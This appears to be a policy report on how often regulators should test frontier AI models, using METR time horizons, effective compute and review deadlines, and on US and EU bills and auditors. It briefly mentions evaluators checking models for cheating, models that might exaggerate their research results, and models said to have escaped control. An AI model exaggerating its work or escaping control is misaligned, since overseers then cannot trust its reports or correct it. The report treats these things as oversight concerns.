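The best-known measure of this kind of growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI model on every task several times and fits a curve:

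p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing a task of about 1.2 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the update, which puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. With the same margin and response time as before, the longest gap between tests is 3.6 × 2 − 4 = 3.2 months, so the regulator should test roughly every quarter.

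That answer depends on which years the trend covers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, gave three doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Longest gap (m = 4, L = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 8.9 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 months |

The confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would allow gaps between checks of 3.0 to 6.6 months. A regulator that plans around the central estimate has roughly an even chance of underestimating the pace, so it should plan around the faster end of the interval.

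The time horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

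An error that large would use up most of a fourfold margin. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, the real margin is only 1.7-fold. At the latest doubling time, that lasts 2.9 months, which is shorter than the response takes. To keep testing every 3.2 months, the regulator would need about a ninefold margin. The problem is smaller if the regulator defines the danger level using the same measurements, because the error then shifts the measured horizon and the danger level together.

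### Objections to a time-horizon trigger

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that they are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the November update added more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

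Changing the tasks also changes the score. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. A developer close to a legal threshold would have an incentive to dispute which tasks belong in the set. But a regulator can't keep the set fixed, because models become too capable for it to measure reliably. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A regulator would have to add harder tasks regularly and run some models on both the old and new sets to keep the scores comparable.

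The right success rate to use depends on the harm. A company that lets a model run its servers unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time, whereas a hacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success. In the earlier example, where β is 0.6, the horizon at 10 percent success is about 39 times the horizon at 50 percent. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent, that would be more than 460 hours, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to test that estimate.

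AI appears to be much less reliable on real work than on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If a danger depends on reliable work in messy conditions, the regulator can probably test less often than METR's trend implies.

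Another objection is that the spacing rule assumes every doubling is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models are already past this range, but if difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks, a model could cross the whole safety margin in one step.

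### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, in exchange for this breadth, an index point has no meaning outside the index.

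A regulator can still space tests when capability is measured in points instead of doublings. If the alarm is k points below the danger level, frontier models gain v points a month, and a response takes L months, the longest safe gap between tests is k/v − L months. With a ten-point margin, a gain of one point a month and a four-month response, that gap is six months. If the pace doubles, the gap falls by much more than half, to one month, because the response time stays the same.

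The index is more useful for estimating how fast AI is improving than for judging how dangerous it is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. To find out which index level corresponds to a particular harm, a regulator would have to run specialised tests alongside the index.

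### The intervals companies have used

Early company policies spaced tests by "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra computation. If a developer uses twice the compute with a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The policies also set time limits, because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model with little extra compute.

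| Policy | Test again after effective compute grows | Or after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

Anthropic's first policy called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and included a sixfold safety margin. A model that narrowly passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 in the margin. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows almost 14-fold a year. Fourfold growth then takes about six months, and Anthropic would have had just under two more months to test and secure the model before growth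 used up the rest of the margin.

Compute grows much faster within a single training run. A four-month run that uses compute at a steady rate quadruples its cumulative compute in the last three months. Checking at compute intervals therefore leads to tests on versions saved during training, which checking at calendar intervals could miss.

Companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's current framework, from April 2025, requires testing for new frontier models and for changes with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. A regular schedule suits a company whose models change constantly, but it doesn't ensure that the reports are good. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it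 relied on a small staff survey.

### Trigger points in the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the interval to the developer, who chooses the trigger points for lighter tests that do not have to meet the code's full standards. For example, a developer could run an automated hacking test every two weeks and each time training compute doubles, then begin a full evaluation if the score came close to the alarm threshold. Signatories must generally update their reports to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. At the latest doubling time, the best time horizon roughly triples in six months, so those updates could not replace tests during training.

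Light tests are useful because full ones are slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, mostly because runs break and people have to check for cheating. An automated test on a saved version of the model may take only hours. It will miss more, but it only has to show whether a fuller test is due.

The code's flexibility lets a developer justify a long interval by estimating that progress will be slow. The AI Office could prevent this by asking every signatory for its values of d, m and L and the evidence behind them. It has been able to press for answers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to request information and access to models took effect (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

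### When growth is not smooth

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a possible jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the model represented more than eight months of normal progress in about two, and extrapolated a time horizon of 87 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks could then measure. If horizons normally double every four months, eight months of progress quadruples them. A model just below the alarm could then have a successor at the danger level two months later, while the spacing rule would have allowed four months between tests.

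Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for the jump. Anthropic may only have caught up with its rivals, or it may have brought future gains forward by training an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. A regulator could anticipate a jump caused by model size, because the developer knows the size of a training run before it starts. The regulator could require extra tests on saved versions of the model whenever a planned run was several times larger than the last. A jump caused by a new training method would give no such warning, so the margin should be at least as large as the biggest jump the regulator thinks plausible.

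Models also improve after training ends. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two different sets of supporting software and measured horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. That difference equals more than two months of progress at the latest doubling time. The two estimates have wide, overlapping ranges, but GPT-4o scored significantly higher across the tasks with one set than with the other. A released model therefore needs retesting when better tools appear, even if its weights have not changed.

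### AI that speeds up AI research

The spacing rule is hardest to apply when AI models themselves shorten the doubling time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The measurement comes from an internal version of Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's explanation.

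Suppose time horizons had been doubling every four months and growth then sped up by the same factor. With the fourfold margin and four-month response, the longest allowable gap between tests would fall from four months to 2.2 months at the low end of METR's range and to zero at the central estimate. At the high end, safeguards would arrive more than a month late even with continuous testing. The published doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such speedup so far, but it covers public models from several companies.

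When researchers work faster, the doubling time does not shorten in proportion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress might take roughly ten times as much research labour, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, and new ideas become harder to find. Kwa (2026) estimated from an eightfold rise in merged code that the output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled, although others at METR disagreed. By Cotra's reasoning, even if researchers' output did double, progress would speed up by much less than a factor of two. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the process later.

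Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggest that models are much better at the engineering in a research project than at answering its open-ended questions. Agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These studies are compatible with METR's finding, since a model that runs experiments well can speed up a team that supplies the ideas. But they suggest that frontier models cannot yet replace that team. They also show that repeating such a test every quarter would be difficult. Once a method is public, the next generation of models may learn it in training, so a regulator would need a steady supply of unpublished results. A model might also exaggerate what it had achieved, so the regulator would need people or independent software to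 check its work.

### Acting on a forecast

A regulator should act on a forecast if the expected harm exceeds the cost of acting. The expected harm depends on the probability that the ability becomes dangerous before the regulator could test again and respond. Suppose the next test is three months away, the response takes four months, and a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of danger within those seven months. Acting now is worthwhile if it would prevent harm more than ten times its cost.

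The case for acting on a forecast is strongest when a safeguard takes a long time to build. If better protection for a model's weights takes 12 months, a fourfold margin gives only 7.2 months of warning at the latest doubling time. The developer would have to start almost five months before the alarm, based only on a forecast. The work would still be useful if the forecast were wrong.

Thresholds based on the pace of progress also require forecasts, because pace takes months to measure. Cotra reports that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects this. In November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought it already had. If the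 company waited for another full year of data, the acceleration would be long under way before any safeguard applied.

A forecast is a poor reason to block a particular model that testers could examine directly, and it can change too quickly to serve as a legal trigger. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March that already looked much too low. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

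Forecasts of automated research have moved even further. In August, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought it likely in 2027. A rule tied to their forecast would have tightened abruptly because of a report whose key evidence was secret. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave only about a 30 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its AI-research thresholds by the end of 2027.

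Even the lower forecast is high enough to justify testing more often and starting security work early. A regulator could bring the next test forward whenever a credible forecast put the danger before the scheduled test date, but require test results before stopping a release.

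## Setting the time limit, the powers and the rules for revision

A law that requires a test must also specify how long the review may last, what happens if officials miss the deadline, who decides, how much evidence they need and whether the developer can appeal. American politicians proposed or adopted at least six sets of rules on these points between June and December 2026. Only one, a presidential order, had taken effect by early December.

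### How long a review should last

The average number of reviews under way equals the number of models arriving each month multiplied by the length of a review in months. If five models arrive each month and each review takes 45 days, or 1.5 months, officials will have an average of 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 reviews under way.

| Length of review | Reviews under way at 5 models a month | At 10 models a month | Growth in the best time horizon during one review |
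|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 | 10 | 1.2-fold |
| 45 days | 7.5 | 15 | 1.3-fold |
| 90 days | 15 | 30 | 1.8-fold |

The last column shows roughly how far a rival outside the system could advance while a developer waits, if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

An agency staffed for the average workload would often fall behind, because models do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each review takes 45 days, an agency with eight review teams would have too few about a third of the time. It would need 12 teams to reduce that to about 4 percent. Updates add to the workload. Anthropic alone released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, and the agency would need far more staff if the law required a full review of every version instead of only major changes.

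President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days. SiliconANGLE reported that an earlier draft set the limit at 90 days and that several technology executives objected to it. If developers submitted five covered models a month, the shorter limit would cut the average number of reviews under way from 15 to five, but officials would have a third of the time for each. This access comes before the developer releases the model to its first "trusted partners", so officials may see it well before the public does.

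Thirty days is enough for METR's time-horizon evaluation, but not for a laboratory trial with novices. The government's two interventions in June were shorter than 30 days. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group for 13. These interventions are weak evidence of how a routine system would perform, because officials had only a few models to consider.

### If the reviewer is late

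When a deadline passes without a decision, the law can either let the developer proceed or make it keep waiting. If the developer may proceed, it can gain by answering officials' questions slowly. If it has to wait, officials have little reason to hurry, and an underfunded agency could unintentionally block every new model by missing its deadlines.

The better default when a review runs late depends on what the developer wants to do next. Difficult cases are the most likely to overrun, so a model whose review is late is probably more dangerous than average. But if the review later goes badly, the developer can withdraw a monitored service, which it can't do with published weights. A law could therefore pause the time limit while the developer owes answers, allow officials one extension with written reasons, and then, if the review is still unfinished, permit a limited service but not publication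 of the weights.

The June order does not provide for an extension. But OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before it released GPT-5.6 widely, so the formal deadline may matter less than what a company expects officials to do if it releases a model without their agreement.

### Who decides and what they have to prove

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment that usually precedes federal standards. The order rules out mandatory licensing and gives developers no new right to go to court.

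Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but much less reason to hide the timetable, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the number of models delayed, since publishing those would not help anyone cheat.

A bipartisan group of six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The threshold for catastrophe is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. The developer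 could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress uses similar figures but makes it harder for the government to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and the government would then have to prove the risk in court before blocking the model. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates objected. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) says the bill would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it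 already was. The Commerce Department's actions in June support this, since it used an export-control directive to force two models offline three days after their release.

Both bills use "imminent" risk as the standard, which works poorly when the danger is uncertain. If tests leave a 10 percent chance that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a delay may be well justified, but a judge could still reasonably find that catastrophe was not imminent. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to resolve the doubt, but developers of safe models would have to go through the same process.

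Two newer bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability, which resembles the adjustable speed limit in economic theory.

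In the EU, the developer decides whether to release a model, and the European Commission can step in before or after release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no time limit for an evaluation, so a developer does not have to wait for one, but it also cannot be sure that the Commission has finished with its model.

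California normally requires incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, and New York within 72 hours. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days after its security alarm. If both laws had covered the incident, OpenAI would have met both deadlines, but its agents had been active for more than a week, so better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

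### What each design would do

The table covers the main American designs and the EU's law as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | Status | Main time limit | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | In force; testing framework unpublished | Up to 30 days of voluntary access | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Limits on state laws end after three years | A court, if a developer broke the rules |
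| FRONTIER Act, July version | Sent to House committees; since revised | Emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Secretary of Commerce |
| Senate leaders' talks | Stalled by 29 September | None made public | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; under revision | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | A court, at the government's request |
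| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Most measures start after 18 months | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Approval needed before release | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours | Nobody, under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours | Nobody, under this law |
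| EU AI Act | Commission enforcing since 2 August | No fixed length | European Commission |

The Great American AI Act was a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act and had the same six sponsors. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The House referred the later bill to its committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

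In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they disagreed about who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

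### Arguments over mandatory approval

Opponents of mandatory approval object first to the delay. If 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, officials delay 49 safe models for every dangerous one they examine. At 45 days each, those delays total about six years. In the meantime, customers go without the benefits of the safe models, including better tools for defending computer systems.

Opponents also worry about losing ground to rivals, which was Trump's reason for shelving the first version of the order in May. A rule that covers all American developers does not put one of them behind another, but a foreign company outside the rule can catch up. If American developers are six months ahead, a 45-day hold on release cuts their lead in public products by a quarter. Their lead in research shrinks less, because they can keep using the model internally and training its successor.

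The third objection is capture, in which the regulator serves a company or politician instead of the public. Large developers employ most of the experts a regulator needs, and they can afford procedures that keep smaller rivals out. Politicians could also abuse the power to approve models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases in which the government gives one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access before an election, or holds back a model while approving one from a company in which the president's family has invested.

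Supporters reply that leaving the decision to developers creates a worse conflict of interest. A company earns money by releasing a model, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on other people. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to senators with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and many other organisations (ARI, 2026). The groups argued that companies had not been fully transparent about models that escaped control, and that voluntary promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

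The Center for American Progress fears abuse of the power to stop a model but would keep it. It argues that the June export controls showed other companies what might happen if they refused a "voluntary" request, so the United States already has licensing in practice. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Even people who dislike licensing have a strong reason to support a formal law, because an informal system can cause the same delays without giving the developer a reason or an appeal.

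The objection about delay is also much weaker if only some models need approval. Suppose developers notify the regulator of all five new models each month, but only one scores inside the safety margin or is due for publication as open weights. If only that one went to a 45-day review, an average of 1.5 reviews would be under way instead of 7.5. This would not protect against a dangerous model that passed the first test, so the regulator would still need an emergency power.

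### Why checkpoints lose force

A checkpoint that is sound when designed can weaken before it is needed. Economic theory distinguishes rules that a regulator will want to keep from rules it will later prefer to replace. Companies may also later want to replace their voluntary promises.

Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. A company that pauses alone loses customers and research time, while its rivals can continue. It loses the most when the race is close and the models are powerful, which is also when the pause would matter most. A promise that depends on one company accepting these losses is therefore likely to fail when it is needed.

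Making such promises legally binding solves only part of the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework, but it could still change the framework. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the developer would have to justify a material change publicly. It would also have to meet minimum requirements, which officials would have 180 days to write. These requirements would provide more protection than the duty to explain, since a company under pressure can nearly always give a reason for relaxing a rule.

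The American testing framework has a different weakness, its secrecy. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). When a rule is secret, officials can quietly waive it for one company or tighten it for another. A developer cannot easily complain of unequal treatment, and Congress cannot tell whether officials are applying the rule at all. The framework also rests on an executive order, which this president or the next can revoke at any time.

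The White House's accord with AI companies is public but weak. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House said each company would form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

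Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise just by signing a contract. The auditor may also arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The commitment on board oversight is even looser, since each company only "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

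The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. A stronger version would add a date for the first audit report, require a published summary and set consequences for a company that misses the deadline.

### Auditors, expiry dates and revision

Outside auditors can reveal when a company has stopped following its rules, but the company often pays them. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If an honest but critical report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, it would cost the auditor $25 million on average. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments that depend on an evaluation's result, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor next time unless the law prevented it.

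The FRONTIER Act deals with this conflict partly by licensing auditors, banning material misstatements in their reports and requiring an annual study of their independence. The regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer, or by requiring a multi-year contract that the developer could not end early. Rotating auditors afterwards would limit their dependence on one client, though each new auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems.

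Expiry dates help prevent a restriction from continuing after the reason for it has gone. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to make a fresh case every 90 days to keep a model suspended. This works well for emergency orders, because they concern one model and officials can gather new evidence about it. An expiry date is riskier for the checkpoint itself, because opponents could end the duty to test models by doing nothing if it lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

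The same reasoning applies to rules that prevent other governments from acting. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objecting that it would turn the floor for state rules into "a federal ceiling". An expiry date limits that damage, but three years is a long time in AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold before the states could act again.

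Delays before a rule starts have the same effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and on the same trend, time horizons would grow 32-fold in that period. To allow for this, the bill would make emergency powers available almost immediately. A legislature could also start simple duties, such as notifying the regulator and keeping test records, well before the complicated standards are ready.

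Scheduled reviews are useful only if missing one has a consequence. A law could require the regulator to review its thresholds, deadlines and tests every six months and publish a decision. If it published nothing, a preset adjustment would take effect. For example, the compute threshold for notification might fall by a third every six months unless officials gave reasons to keep it. If training methods need a third as much compute each year as the year before, the threshold would roughly keep pace but fall somewhat too slowly, since two cuts would leave it at 44 percent of its original level.

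Officials also need the power to both raise and lower thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let them raise its compute and company-size thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. But if a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP turned out to be as dangerous as last year's frontier models, officials could not lower the 10^26 threshold to cover similar models. Congress could keep some protection for small developers by letting officials lower the threshold only to a fixed minimum, such as 10^25.

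## Keeping legitimate research free to proceed

A checkpoint meant for companies that sell frontier models can also hold up people who will never sell one, including academics who train small models, safety researchers who study frontier models, and independent testers. Company staff who try to make models more capable also do research, though they usually have a product in mind.

For academics, the main burden is cost. Suppose a mandatory evaluation costs $200,000, and a chip that performs 125 trillion operations a second rents for $2 an hour. A university experiment that uses 10^22 FLOP would then cost about $44,000 in computing time, and the evaluation would make it more than five times as expensive. The same evaluation would add less than 0.05 percent to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

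Safety researchers need access to the models they study, and when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, outside researchers studying it lost that access too. Safety researchers also run experiments that look alarming, such as training a model to deceive people in order to learn how to detect deception, and a broad ban on dangerous models could stop this work. Independent testers face greater legal risk, because trying to defeat a model's filters can break the provider's terms of use and perhaps a computer-crime law, so cautious testers may not try the most informative attacks.

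Capability researchers in large companies have money and lawyers, so a checkpoint mainly delays them. Some of that delay may be intended, since their work can produce the next dangerous model.

### What two American rules did to biology

There is little direct evidence from AI, so the most useful measurements come from biology. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories that held any of these had to register, and their staff had to pass a government security check.

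*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola, which the rules covered, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the study's figures for papers per million dollars of funding. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

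| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise compared with *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in cost per paper. But papers on the bacterium the rules didn't cover also became more expensive, and adjusting for that reduces the increases to 3.7-fold and 1.5-fold. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for select agents rose sharply after the attacks, and a field that suddenly receives more money may produce fewer papers from each extra dollar. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the rising price of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Morse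 had some reason to defend the rules, having helped to lead the committee that framed the original ones in 1996, but these objections are sound.

Dias and colleagues found that the field had more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations after 2002, although its authors left it more often than *Klebsiella* researchers left theirs. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 percent of researchers said they had spent research money on compulsory security upgrades, and more than 20 percent said the rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey, 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That survey may have missed scientists who had already left because of the rules.

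The benefits are harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, but none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. Without comparable figures from before the rules took effect, nobody can say how many thefts the rules prevented.

At first, officials applied the same controls to every agent on the list, and critics complained that this hampered work on the less dangerous ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered a separate tier for the most dangerous agents, and a federal panel chose 13 for it. An AI regulator could set tiers from the start.

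*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examines a milder restriction. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing human embryonic stem-cell lines, but not on new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for either. Furman and colleagues counted later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited the main stem-cell papers of 1998 to 2000. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect, to estimate what would have happened to stem-cell research without the policy.

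American stem-cell research output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered from 2004 to 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and Americans who worked with foreign partners lost less. Elite universities could raise private money and pay for the separate laboratories that scientists needed if they used both federal and private funding. New Jersey, the first state to fund projects, did not do so until December 2005.

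Counting citations misses work that starts a new line of research, and some of the early decline may reflect uncertainty after the disputed 2000 election. The policy also restricted funding, whereas an AI checkpoint might deny permission to do the research.

A regulator couldn't apply the numbers from either case to AI. Models are harder to contain than microbes because anyone can copy a model, and rich companies do the most expensive AI research. The stem-cell study does suggest that researchers at less wealthy institutions would suffer most. A slump of two or three years would also do more damage in AI, which advances much faster.

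Early complaints in Europe concern uncertainty as well as cost. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes slow progress on the standards and technical guidelines needed to apply the AI Act. A small research group that can't pay lawyers to guess what a missing standard will require, as a large company can, may choose another project.

### Ways to protect research

| Tool | What it protects best | How someone could abuse it |
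|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Small experiments, with no paperwork | Divide a large project into small ones, or fine-tune a powerful open-weight model cheaply |
| Exemption by purpose | Any work that aims at knowledge | Describe product development as research |
| Exemption by institution | Universities and public laboratories | Run a company's project through a friendly university |
| Notification instead of approval | Work that cannot wait | File a vague notice and finish before anyone reads it |
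| Fixed review deadline | Projects that do need approval | Withhold information until time runs out |
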